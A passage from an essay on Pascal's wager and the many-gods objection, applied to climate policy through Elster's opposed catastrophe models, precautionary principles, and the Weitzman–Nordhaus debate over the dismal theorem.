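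Pasternack also treats each column as something a person might choose. He says that a sincere wagerer cannot choose a god who forbids wagering, because that choice would contradict the act of wagering. But a column belongs in the table because it might be true, whether or not anyone would bet on it. If the sceptic-favouring god exists, an unbeliever would get the reward without having chosen that god. Pasternack acknowledges that his rebuttal is incomplete and does not rule out all gods but one. He wants critics to test the gods they invent before using them.

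### What risk analysts leave out

Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, compares choosing a religion with running a nuclear power plant. Safety engineers take precautions even though philosophers can invent endless other disasters. Franklin calls the imaginary argument against precautions the "many catastrophes objection". Similarly, the English judge Lord Denning wrote in 1947 that the law would fail to protect people if it let "fanciful possibilities" stand in the way of a conviction. Franklin says the probabilities in a decision should be a person's own but grounded in evidence. An invented god has no evidence behind him, so he should get a probability of zero.

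Graham Oppy reports in *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)* that Harmon Holcomb made much the same complaint against him, calling his alternative gods speculative constructions that nobody takes seriously. Craig says on his website, Reasonable Faith, that Odin and Zeus are so improbable that people can safely ignore them. Jackson and Rogers add that any decision could have infinitely many possible states, so everyone has to leave some out.

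They are right about ordinary decisions, but whether a possibility can safely be ignored depends on the stakes as well as its probability. If H is 10¹² and a god who rewards unbelief has a probability of one in a billion, ignoring him removes 1,000 units from the calculation, which is twenty times the worldly loss from believing. Engineers can ignore a scenario that improbable because the losses they deal with are much smaller. The wager depends on taking remote chances seriously because the prize is so large, so a defender cannot dismiss rivals just for being remote.

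A further problem is that, under the standard rule for learning from evidence, nothing can raise a probability of exactly zero. Duncan uses this against people whose range of probabilities for God includes zero. They could not come to believe even if a voice from the sky parted the sea in front of witnesses with cameras. They would also refuse to pay a penny for a bet that pays $100 million if God exists. The same reasoning applies to assigning zero to the sceptic-favouring god. Franklin himself allows that an invented god could gain some probability if someone found a "half-way reasonable argument" for him, so his zero cannot be permanent. Duncan's argument from virtue seems to meet at least that standard.

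Franklin also gives an example of a rival view that people actually held. Pascal belonged to the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, and had attacked the more lenient Jesuits in print. Jesuits such as Antoine Sirmond thought that good works done with a good intention might be enough for salvation. If so, people who wagered against God could still win the infinite prize. Pascal's readers in Paris knew this dispute well, and Franklin concludes that Pascal did not state their options fairly.

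For modern readers, Franklin draws up a longer table with illustrative probabilities of 0.7 for materialist atheism, 0.1 for the religion of one's parents, 0.1 for a vague spirituality, 0.01 for Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, and 0.005 for Mormonism. He does not calculate which is the best bet. He compares the person facing this table to an animal deciding whether to look for food in one direction or explore a little more first. Exploring is usually worthwhile when the probabilities rest on little evidence and more is easy to get. On this view, a modern Méré should investigate religion before committing to one. The same advice suits someone who accepts Duncan's modest objection, since with a prize of 10¹², even a change of one in a billion in p − q is worth 1,000 units.

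## Climate catastrophe against economic collapse

Climate policy can raise the same problem of opposed hypotheses, with extinction in place of heaven. *Pascal and decision theory* (Elster, 2003) begins with a plausible model of the atmosphere in which global warming wipes out humankind unless people drastically reduce their use of fossil fuel. The probability may be small or impossible to quantify, but the possibility is in some sense real. No finite benefit of fossil fuel can outweigh a real possibility of extinction, so drastic cuts seem to be required.

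Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, then adds a second plausible model, of the economy. In this model, the cuts cause a global economic collapse, which leads to nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight, and the resulting nuclear winter also wipes out humankind. "Now, what do we do?" Elster asks. He expects readers to recognise the structure of Pascal's wager and the many-gods objection.

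### The two models in one table

With the first model alone, the argument for cutting fossil fuel use is Pascal's argument with an infinite loss instead of an infinite gain. Burning fossil fuel has some chance of a payoff of −∞, while cutting its use has only finite losses. The second model adds a column to the decision table. Let w be the probability of the warming model and k the probability of the collapse model, and suppose they are not both true.

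| | Warming model true (w) | Collapse model true (k) | Neither true | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut drastically | finite | −∞ | finite | −∞ |
| Keep burning | −∞ | finite | finite | −∞ |

Cutting emissions corresponds to wagering for God, and the benefits of fossil fuel correspond to Méré's worldly pleasures. The model in which cuts cause economic collapse corresponds to the god who favours sceptics. Each option carries an infinite loss under one of the two models, so both have an expected value of −∞, even if the warming model is a thousand times more probable than the collapse model.

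Méré could not believe at will, but a government can cut emissions without believing that the warming model is true. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, compares this to buying fire insurance without believing that your house will burn down next year. Haller, in *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, draws on Pascal and William James to argue that self-interest gives people a reason to take precautions against catastrophes predicted by models they are unsure about, even if ethics does not move them. Elster's second model is a problem for any argument of this kind because it is also uncertain and predicts that the precaution itself will cause a catastrophe.

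The tie depends on treating extinction as an infinite loss, and Elster's own discussion of heaven gives a reason to question that. Suppose heaven offers the same finite happiness every year forever, and a person values each year at a fixed fraction r of the year before it. Its present value, measured in years of happiness, is then:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If r is 0.97, eternity is worth about 33 years, and Pascal's argument fails. If the person values a year t years away at 1/(1 + t), the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit and the argument still works. The same calculation applies to humanity's future. Many philosophers object to giving people's lives less weight because they come later. But even without discounting, a species that would eventually die out anyway loses only a finite future. Rendall likewise treats the loss as enormous but finite.

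If the loss L is finite and making the cuts costs c, the condition from the case of the two opposed gods applies again, and cutting is better if w − k is greater than c/L. For example, if L is 1,000,000 and c is 1,000, w must exceed k by more than 0.1 percentage points.

If both models were true, humankind would die out under either policy. A column for this case would subtract the same amount from both rows and leave the comparison unchanged.

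### Nuclear power, a dying lake and visitors from space

Elster's *Risk, uncertainty and nuclear power* (1979) compares nuclear with fossil power using the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Elster takes nuclear power to have the worse worst outcome, and on that premise maximin favours fossil power. But in the warming model of 2003, fossil fuel can wipe out humankind, and no reactor accident could be worse than that. The choice under maximin therefore depends on which disasters a person considers.

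Maximin needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them, but it also ignores them when they are known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which the first option pays 7 or 6 and the second pays 15 or 5, depending on the scenario. Maximin picks the first option because its worst payoff, 6, is higher than the second option's, 5. If the first scenario has a probability of 0.99, however, the expected values are 6.99 and 14.9, and choosing the first option would be absurd.

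When both of Elster's models are in the table, maximin does not favor either policy, since the worst outcome of each is extinction. Other rules for choosing without probabilities may give an answer, but they sometimes differ on which choice is cautious. The encyclopedia describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it. The chemical would do some harm to land animals that drink the water. Hansson values the lake's death at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

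| | Only the chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because that can fall short of the best choice by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by 7. Hansson considers doing nothing the cautious choice, since treating the lake could make matters worse than leaving it alone.

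Rendall adapts an example from Elster's 1979 article, in which commercial television broadcasts might attract visitors from outer space, who might destroy the Earth or might save it from some other threat. Rendall doubts that the two probabilities are exactly equal, and suggests that without better information it is rational to use even a flimsy analogy or a vague hunch. This raises the question of whether we should stop broadcasting shows like *The Simpsons* because of a hunch that the visitors are slightly more likely to destroy the Earth than to save it.

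Rendall thinks the question is worth considering, since being used to television does not show that it is safe. But a person with only a hunch hardly knows which probability is larger, and might change their mind tomorrow after thinking of another analogy. The two possibilities then neither cancel nor support a decision. Some evidence about the visitors' intentions would be needed before they gave anyone a reason for or against broadcasting.

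### Manson and the catastrophe principle

Elster's note to the two models refers to a 1999 work by the philosopher Neil Manson. Manson's target was the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against a serious threat before the science is settled. The countries around the North Sea adopted a version in 1987 to control pollution, and many others followed. Manson's 2002 article on how to formulate the principle found the same three parts in every version, as Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain:

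- The damage condition states what kind of harm counts.
- The knowledge condition states how much people must know about the causal link between the activity and the harm.
- The remedy states what they should do about it.

If an activity meets the first two conditions, people should apply the remedy. For example, the activity could be burning fossil fuel, the harm could be climate change, and the remedy could be a carbon tax. Changing the conditions produces very different principles. The table compares what Manson calls the catastrophe principle with versions from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a 1998 conference at Wingspread, and the philosopher David Resnik.

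| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | Full scientific certainty is unnecessary | Do not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may remain unproven | Take precautionary measures |
| Resnik | Serious harm | The threat is plausible | Take reasonable measures |
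| Catastrophe principle | Catastrophe | The threat is possible | Take the proposed measure |

"Possible" in the last row means only that, for all anyone knows, the harm could happen. Such a principle may look like good sense where the stakes are highest, since it does not make people wait for proof that a disaster is on its way. Manson's objection is that it also forbids its own remedy:

1. For all anyone knows, burning fossil fuel could end in catastrophe.
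2. The catastrophe principle therefore requires people to cut their emissions.
3. For all anyone knows, cutting emissions could also end in catastrophe. In Manson's story, which Rendall reports, the cuts cause a worldwide depression, militarist governments come to power, and a thermonuclear war follows.
4. The principle therefore requires a remedy for the cuts too, and the obvious remedy is not to make them.

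The third step works for nearly any remedy, because it takes little imagination to connect an action to a disaster. Turner and Hartzell compare the disastrous remedy to a god who punishes people for believing as a precaution.

A defender might add that the principle applies only when the remedy itself could not cause a catastrophe. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay on Manson's article, argues that this repair fails because nobody can rule out a catastrophe from the remedy. The restricted principle would therefore never require anything, while the original makes contradictory demands.

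The catastrophe principle forbids both policies even if one disaster is more probable or worse than the other, so it fails without any calculation of expected utility. Manson's argument shows only that the principle cannot choose between the policies. One of them may still be far more dangerous, so a critic who says that the disasters "cancel" is claiming more than the argument establishes.

### Sunstein's charge of incoherence

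The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Precautions & nature*, makes a similar complaint about the strongest versions of the precautionary principle. These versions require people to avoid any step that creates a risk of harm, but regulation creates risks too, so the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates". Inaction is also risky, so it doesn't satisfy the principle either. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on some risks and overlook others. Sunstein (2003) discusses examples including arsenic regulation, nuclear power and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

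Sunstein's objection works with realistic examples. If a country closes a nuclear power station and burns coal instead, it avoids a possible meltdown, but more people breathe smoke, which has well-documented harms. A stricter knowledge condition would therefore rule out Manson's invented disasters without answering Sunstein. A stricter damage condition does help against him, because a principle that covers only threats to humankind's survival can ignore the higher energy bills and lost jobs that come with emissions cuts. It runs into trouble only if the cuts also threaten survival, as they do in Elster's second model.

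The weak versions avoid both objections, partly because they require so little, and Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could reject them. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company can take no precautions and still conform to the Rio wording, as long as it does not give scientific uncertainty as its excuse.

The charge soon reached the public debate over climate policy. During the Copenhagen climate meeting in December 2009, Kiesling (2009), in *Somin and Lambert on the Responsible Use of the Precautionary Principle*, noted how much the principle has in common with Pascal's wager. She reported the law professor Ilya Somin's demand that anyone who applies it to the environment also apply it to the likely economic and environmental effects of climate policy. The demand is fair, but meeting it requires examining the dangers of both policies, and one may well turn out to be more dangerous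 than the other.

### Real and merely conceivable possibilities

Elster thinks that only a real possibility of extinction, not an abstract one, can justify drastic measures. He suggests that a possibility might count as real only if it rests on an explicit causal model, which would rule out coincidences and philosophers' inventions such as Descartes's deceiving demon. His example of a merely abstract possibility is that humankind lives in a computer simulation that somebody might switch off.

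The Jesuits whom Pascal mocked had a simpler test. They counted an opinion as probable if at least one doctor of the church held it, and they let people act on it even if the opposite opinion was more probable. For example, someone could deliberately tire himself out to avoid fasting if a respectable authority had held that this excused him. A test like this would let governments base climate policy on whichever expert they liked. But Elster credits the Jesuits with at least stating a criterion. Pascal never proposed one, though his argument needs it too.

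According to Elster, the wager succeeds only if Christianity is the one religion offering infinite rewards that has a real possibility of being true. If no such religion does, there is nothing to wager on, and if another one does, the many-gods objection applies. Pascal's claim that Christianity has better evidence than Islam is not enough, because a religion can be more plausible than its rival without being a real possibility. Similarly, an explanation that breaks one well-established law of nature is more plausible than one that breaks two, but that is no reason to think the one law was broken.

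The causal-model test rules out the demon, but it does not decide between Elster's two models, because both describe a chain of causes and he calls both plausible. The German philosopher Hans Jonas wanted decision makers to give the prophecy of doom more weight than the prophecy of bliss, at least where the threat is well grounded and more than a "fearful fantasy". But the collapse model is also a prophecy of doom, so his rule does not decide between the two either, unless the collapse model turns out to be less well grounded than the climate model.

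A passage from the essayist Michel de Montaigne, which Elster quotes for another purpose, suggests a way to take the weaker possibilities into account. Montaigne let an old woman's dreams tip the balance when the other scale was empty. On this view, flimsy reasons never outweigh solid ones and matter only when the solid ones are absent or evenly matched. A government could then consider the possibility of alien visitors without letting it override climate science.

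Stephen Gardiner, who wanted to rescue a precautionary principle from Manson's objection, took the maximin rule and restricted it. In his 2006 article, people should follow maximin only under four conditions:

- They have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
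- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner thinks that climate change fits these conditions well, and that people who oppose precautions are disputing whether the conditions hold. The fourth condition answers the economist John Harsanyi's complaint that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, in case a car hit them. It also has to deal with Elster's second model, because if the collapse model is realistic, cutting emissions has an unacceptable outcome too, and maximin no longer guarantees a tolerable minimum. The argument therefore depends heavily on what counts as "realistic", which Gardiner leaves undefined.

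Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can define such a condition well. If the slightest sign of danger counts as a threat, every risky activity is a threat, and people's sense of danger is often wrong. For years people thought that forest fires always harmed the environment, but ecologists now disagree. If a threat requires evidence, someone has to decide how much. If the requirement is too high, the principle doesn't apply where the science is uncertain, which is where its supporters wanted to use it.

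This is a good reason to distrust a high threshold, but not to reject every threshold. People can have good evidence that a mechanism exists while knowing little about how likely it is to end in disaster. Resnik's version relies on this difference, since he counts a threat as plausible if scientific arguments support it, for instance by analogy or precedent, even when its probability is tiny. A knowledge condition about mechanisms would exclude the demon and still apply to much of climate science.

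Even so, a threshold cannot replace a comparison. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that a precautionary principle has to treat some catastrophic risk, or some increase in it, as acceptable, because otherwise the smallest increase would outweigh any benefit. The paper then sets out to prove that each way of making this allowance violates a condition that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should satisfy. Expected utility with a finite loss needs no such allowance, because it gives the loss less weight when its probability is smaller.

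### Are the two models equally well supported?

Rendall thinks that either cutting emissions or increasing them might leave the world permanently impoverished, but that increasing them is much more likely to do so. Climate change has a well-understood causal mechanism, and both theory and observation give good reasons to think that higher concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous than lower ones.

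This evidence is strongest for the first link in the chain, that emissions warm the planet, and weaker for the last, that warming wipes out humankind. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Don't Worry*, people confuse the expected scenarios of manageable warming, which come from an accumulation of scientific evidence, with the extreme ones, which do not. If that is right, the fame of climate science can make extinction by warming look better supported than it is. This criticism does not undermine Rendall's comparison, because he claims only that more greenhouse gas is more dangerous than less.

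The collapse model is uncertain from its first step. Emissions cuts do not have to cause a collapse, since several rich countries, including Britain, have reduced their emissions for decades while their economies grew. But none of them gave up most of its fossil fuel in a few years, and cuts that sudden could do serious damage. The next step, from collapse to war, has some historical support because the depression of the 1930s helped militarists gain power in Germany and Japan. However, the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic slump of 2020 did not lead to nuclear war. Even after such a war, some people might survive the nuclear winter.

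Each of these steps has to happen for the chain to reach extinction. Suppose that drastic cuts have a 10% chance of causing a collapse, that a collapse has a 5% chance of causing nuclear war, and that such a war has a 5% chance of ending humankind. These figures are invented, but they show how the steps combine:

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or one in 4,000

A chance of one in 4,000 is still far too large to ignore when humankind is at stake. But the last two steps in the collapse model also apply to unchecked warming. Severe warming could wreck harvests and coastal cities, and the resulting economic collapse could also lead to war. If unchecked warming has a 20% chance of causing a collapse, the same two steps give it a one in 2,000 chance of ending humankind through war, not counting any deaths from the heat itself. The comparison then depends largely on which policy is more likely to wreck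 the world economy. Economists can study that question, but nobody can gather data on what a sceptic-favouring god prefers.

The comparison also has more than two options. Turner and Hartzell distinguish several kinds of precaution. People can abstain from a risky activity, make the harm less likely, reduce its size, or prepare to repair it afterwards. Elster's second model is a warning about drastic abstention, and it gives little reason to reject a slower change. The table below again uses invented figures. L is still 1,000,000, the gradual cut costs 500 and the sudden one costs 1,000.

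| Policy | Extinction through warming | Extinction through the cuts | Expected loss, including cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep burning | 1% | 0% | 10,000 |
| Cut gradually | 0.3% | 0.05% | 4,000 |
| Cut suddenly | 0.1% | 0.5% | 7,000 |

If the sudden cut had a 1% chance of ending humankind through collapse, its expected loss would rise to 12,000 and it would be worse than burning. The gradual cut would still be the best of the three. A government that learned of a real danger in the most drastic remedy would therefore have reason to look for a less dangerous one, but would not have to give up on precaution.

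### Acting on the better-supported risk

The many-gods objection works well against anyone who argues for drastic emissions cuts from the bare possibility of catastrophe, and equally well against anyone who argues for continuing to burn fossil fuel from the bare possibility of nuclear war. It does not defeat an argument that the risk from higher emissions is greater and better supported than the risk from reducing them. To answer that argument, a critic has to show that the collapse model is about as probable as the warming model, or that nobody can tell which is more probable.

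Rendall adds that this reasoning will not paralyse people in ordinary life. Nearly any action could conceivably prove catastrophic, but we usually have no more reason to fear acting than doing nothing. He thinks only a few threats, such as climate change and thermonuclear war, have a causal mechanism good enough to break this balance. The number may grow as technology develops, and if it does, he would accept the extra restrictions.

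A danger is not fanciful just because it is improbable. The physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, took seriously the chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the Earth's atmosphere. Rendall considers this reasonable even if the chance was only about three in a million. Compton's colleagues could investigate the danger by calculating whether the reaction would sustain itself, but nobody could do the same for visitors who might be watching television.

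## Weitzman's dismal theorem and unlimited climate losses

The comparison between burning fossil fuel and cutting its use assumed that extinction would be a finite loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from a climate catastrophe may be infinite. He called this result the "dismal theorem". Each of Weitzman's possible disasters has a finite loss, and the infinity appears only when the losses are weighted by probability and added up, as in the St Petersburg game, whereas Pascal put an infinite reward directly into his table.

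### How the expected loss becomes infinite

The theorem concerns disasters whose size depends on something that people can estimate only roughly. Weitzman's main example is climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays there. His argument has four steps:

1. People have to estimate such a quantity from a limited number of observations, which include few catastrophes or none.
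2. They are therefore unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Allowing for this produces a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse.
3. Losing consumption hurts more the less a person has left. In Weitzman's model, this harm rises exponentially with the scale of the disaster.
4. The harm therefore grows faster than its probability shrinks, and the products of the two add up to infinity.

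The second step is the least obvious. Suppose outcomes follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If people know its spread exactly, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations on the bad side is about one in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate the spread from ten observations, the right curve is the Student-t distribution, which looks much the same in the middle but makes that chance about one in 2,700. More observations make the tail thinner, but it stays fat no matter how many observations people collect.

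A simple sum shows how the last step works for a disaster that could halve people's consumption any number of times. Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value for relative risk aversion, which measures how steeply the harm rises as people get poorer. The utility of consumption C is then −1/C. If C is 1 today, n halvings cause a harm of 2ⁿ − 1. The table compares a thin tail, in which n halvings have a probability of 1/8ⁿ, with a fat tail, in which the probability is 1/(8n³).

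| Halvings | Harm | Thin-tail probability | Harm × probability | Fat-tail probability | Harm × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.125 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/64 | 0.047 | 1/64 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 7 | 1/512 | 0.014 | 1/216 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 1 in a billion | 0.000001 | 1/8,000 | 0.128 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 1 in 10¹⁸ | almost 0 | 1/64,000 | 16.4 |

The two tails agree exactly about one and two halvings, so evidence about milder disasters would not tell people which one is right. The thin-tail products add up to about 0.19. The fat-tail products eventually grow without limit, so their sum is infinite. (Strictly, Weitzman's theorem concerns the present value of one extra unit of consumption guaranteed for the future, which rises even faster as people get poorer.)

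### Twenty-two studies of climate sensitivity

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity and a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C. Weitzman studied the values above that range. For each of the 22 published studies behind the IPCC's summary, he took the value that sensitivity had a 5% chance of exceeding. He treated the studies as equally credible and averaged these values, which gave 7°C. From the same studies he estimated a 1% chance that sensitivity exceeds 10°C.

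Weitzman then allowed for carbon that warming itself might release from permafrost, wetlands and the seabed. Without any feedback, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.2°C. With a feedback of strength g, the warming is 1.2/(1 − g). A 2006 study by Margaret Torn and John Harte suggested that these releases add about 0.067 to g. The effect is small for moderate values and very large for high ones:

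- 3°C becomes 3.6°C.
- 7°C becomes 11.5°C.
- 10°C becomes 22.6°C.

Weitzman rounded the last two figures down and assumed a 5% chance of warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, over about two centuries. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

These figures are now out of date. The IPCC's latest full assessment of the physical science, from 2021, keeps the best estimate of 3°C but narrows the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C. Its very likely range, which has a probability of at least 90%, is 2°C to 5°C. If half of the remaining probability lies above that range, the 5% point is about 5°C instead of 7°C, and Weitzman's feedback adjustment would raise it to about 7°C instead of 11.5°C.

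This makes extreme warming less likely than Weitzman feared, but it does not refute the theorem, which depends on how quickly the probability falls above 5°C. The IPCC's range doesn't specify that. Climate sensitivity also leaves out how much carbon dioxide people will emit, which may well be enough to more than double the pre-industrial concentration.

### Why an infinite loss cannot rank policies

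Suppose the expected loss really is infinite. Cutting emissions would make extreme warming less likely, but the expected loss would stay infinite unless the cuts changed the shape of the tail. If a policy divided every fat-tail probability in the table by a thousand, the sum would still be infinite. Like SAFE BET, the policy would be far safer but would not have a higher expected utility.

The many-gods objection applies even to a policy that eliminated the climate tail completely, because such a policy could have its own path to catastrophe, such as Elster's route through economic collapse to nuclear war. Weitzman asks how the fat tail of climate change compares with the fat tails of possible remedies, including nuclear power, geoengineering and storing carbon on the ocean floor. If each path has its own unlimited expected loss, every policy has an expected utility of −∞ and the theorem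 can't rank them.

This is a tie, not an undefined sum. Utility in the example is −1/C, which is never above 0, so no policy offers an infinite gain to weigh against the infinite loss.

Some catastrophes are not rivals in this sense. If an asteroid is equally likely to hit the Earth whatever people emit, it affects every policy alike, much like a god who damns everyone. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the climate economist William Nordhaus made the related point that the dismal theorem contains no policies. It describes an expected loss, but a decision depends on how much each policy would change that loss. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would give people no reason to choose one policy over another, however terrible they were.

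### Nordhaus's criticism

Nordhaus had already argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that its conditions are too limited to cover many uncertain situations. His 2010 paper explains why with a simpler model. Let c be consumption and α be relative risk aversion. If the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to cᵏ, the worst outcomes contribute to expected utility in proportion to an integral that starts at c = 0:

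∫ cᵏ × c^(1 − α) dc

The expected loss is finite only if k + 2 − α is greater than 0. With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, the expression equals 1, so the expected loss is finite. With k = 1 and α = 3.5, it equals −0.5, so the expected loss is infinite. The theorem therefore requires a very fat tail, very strong risk aversion, or both.

Nordhaus also thinks the utility function is unrealistic when consumption is near zero. Suppose deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Weitzman's function implies that people should pay even if the chance of a collision is 10⁻²⁰, or even 10 to the power of minus one million. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive. Nordhaus warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety", a line Weitzman (2009) quotes in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*.

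The asteroid example is an effective argument against an infinite loss. Nordhaus gives three pieces of evidence that the tail is not fat enough to produce such a loss, but this evidence is more mixed.

Nordhaus first objects to averaging the upper 5% points of the 22 studies. Combining independent studies should narrow the uncertainty, but averaging their margins of error loses this benefit. In his example, one sample has 10 observations and another has 10,000, and averaging their margins gives one about 18 times as wide as pooling the data would. Weitzman answers that most climate scientists would treat the studies as different models, not as repeated samples from the same one. He adds that he would still find the numbers disturbing if the chance of exceeding 6.4°C, the median of the 22 upper points, were 2% instead of 5%.

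The second part is a limit on climate sensitivity. Ice from the Vostok station in Antarctica records about 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels, which rose and fell together. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so this correlation exaggerates the warming that carbon dioxide causes. Nordhaus uses the exaggerated figure as a ceiling and suggests ruling out sensitivities above about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply in his original article, arguing that even if the temperature has a ceiling, nobody knows how much harm warming up to that ceiling would do.

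For his third argument, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half were rare, and the tail was too thin to meet the theorem's conditions unless people are more averse to risk than economists usually observe. This is useful evidence about how societies cope with war and collapsing commodity prices. But those countries could trade with the rest of the world, and some received aid from it, whereas a planetary disaster would leave nobody outside to help.

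### Very large losses instead of infinite ones

Weitzman's reply is that his argument does not need a literally infinite loss. Anyone can remove the infinity by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some minimum, but the answer then depends on the minimum they choose. The sums from the halving example show the difference:

| Include disasters up to | Consumption left | Thin-tail sum | Fat-tail sum |
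|---|---|---|---|
| 7 halvings | about 1% | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10 halvings | about 0.1% | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 20 halvings | about a millionth | 0.19 | 40.4 |

The cutoff for the calculation hardly matters with a thin tail, but with a fat tail the result depends mostly on disasters that nobody has observed. Nordhaus describes the same problem with building codes. If planning for rarer and rarer earthquakes means building 100, 200, 400, then 1,000 metres from a fault, and the distance keeps growing without limit, there is no best distance.

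Weitzman sets the minimum by asking what people would give up to avoid a small risk of civilisation ending. If they value its survival at 1,000 times current consumption per head, they would give up about 83% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. At 100 times, which is roughly the value studies suggest for an individual's life, the same formula gives about 33%. Both figures are finite, but they differ so much that a government could hardly plan for both.

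The harm from high temperatures is just as uncertain. Economists often assume that warming of T degrees multiplies consumption by 1/(1 + γT²), where γ is a constant. Weitzman prefers e^(−γT²). If both formulas leave 97% of consumption at 3°C, they still give similar results at 10°C (74% and 71%) but differ widely at 20°C (42% and 26%). Observations of modest warming could not show which formula is right, and both may be far too optimistic about 20°C of warming.

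Nordhaus hopes that if people are heading for disaster, they will learn this in time to change course. Weitzman doubts this because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. He cites estimates that about 70% of any amount added remains after ten years, 35% after a century and 20% after a thousand years.

Weitzman accuses Nordhaus of using "guilt by association" in his argument about other catastrophes. Weitzman counts about half a dozen serious candidates, including pandemics, asteroids, biotechnology, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation, and thinks each may deserve its own analysis. He considers climate change the most worrying. He estimated that a climate cataclysm within two centuries was roughly 10,000 times as likely as a large asteroid impact. That comparison relied on his old 1% figure, but the method is reasonable. He could not use it if the losses were infinite,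 because both catastrophes would then have the same expected loss despite their different probabilities.

Weitzman's reply succeeds against critics who dismiss the theorem just because it contains an infinity, but it also weakens what the theorem can prove. If losses are finite, a fat tail can make a catastrophe matter more than all milder outcomes combined, but people still have to work out which policy makes the catastrophe more likely.

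### Finite stakes and two advisers

Matthew Rendall (2011) argues in *Climate change and the threat of disaster* that because there will be so many future generations, any significant risk of catastrophe justifies drastic and expensive emissions cuts unless people discount the future. When he later discusses Weitzman, he argues, as described above, that the loss is finite, so probabilities matter, and that a well-understood mechanism makes high emissions the more likely route to disaster. A larger loss makes the cost of cutting emissions matter less, but it cannot show which policy is more dangerous.

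Weitzman was less careful in his own advice on uncertain theories. He imagined a policy maker who gives his fat-tailed theory and a critic's thin-tailed one a 50% chance each, and said that policy should lean towards his theory because ignoring it would do so much harm if it were right. This is sensible when the losses are finite. But if the fat-tailed theory implied an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that it was right would dominate the decision. A critic could then invent an equally fat tail for the dangers of cutting emissions, and the two policies would tie again.

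Weitzman compared his policy maker to a homeowner whose two advisers disagree about fire insurance, and Rendall put numbers on the example. The insurance costs $200 a year and pays $500,000 if the house burns down. The first adviser puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000, and the second puts it at 1 in 1,000. The homeowner thinks there is a 60% chance that the first adviser is right and a 40% chance that the second is. The expected payout is:

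- If the first adviser is right: 0.6 × 0.0001 × 500,000 = $30
- If the second adviser is right: 0.4 × 0.001 × 500,000 = $200

The total is $230, so the insurance is worth $30 more than it costs. The homeowner should buy it even though the more credible adviser's figure gives an expected payout of only $50. Buying is worthwhile as long as the second adviser has more than a one-third chance of being right.

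People make such choices all the time. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) points out that the IPCC calls anything with a probability below 5% "extremely unlikely". Most dangers people insure against, such as car crashes, are extremely unlikely in this sense.

Fire insurance doesn't start fires, however, so the example has no equivalent of the sceptic-favouring god. Suppose the homeowner is instead considering a sprinkler system that costs $200 a year. It would prevent the loss from a fire, but it might also malfunction and ruin the house, with probability q. The combined chance of a fire is 0.00046, so the expected benefit of the sprinklers is:

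(0.00046 − q) × 500,000 − 200

The sprinklers are worth buying only if q is below 0.00006, or about one in 17,000. A flood can make them a bad purchase even if it is much less likely than a fire, because their cost offsets most of the benefit. If the house were worth $500 million, q could be as high as 0.0004596, which is almost the chance of a fire. Larger stakes make cancellation harder, as they do with the two opposed gods.

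### Giving worse outcomes more weight

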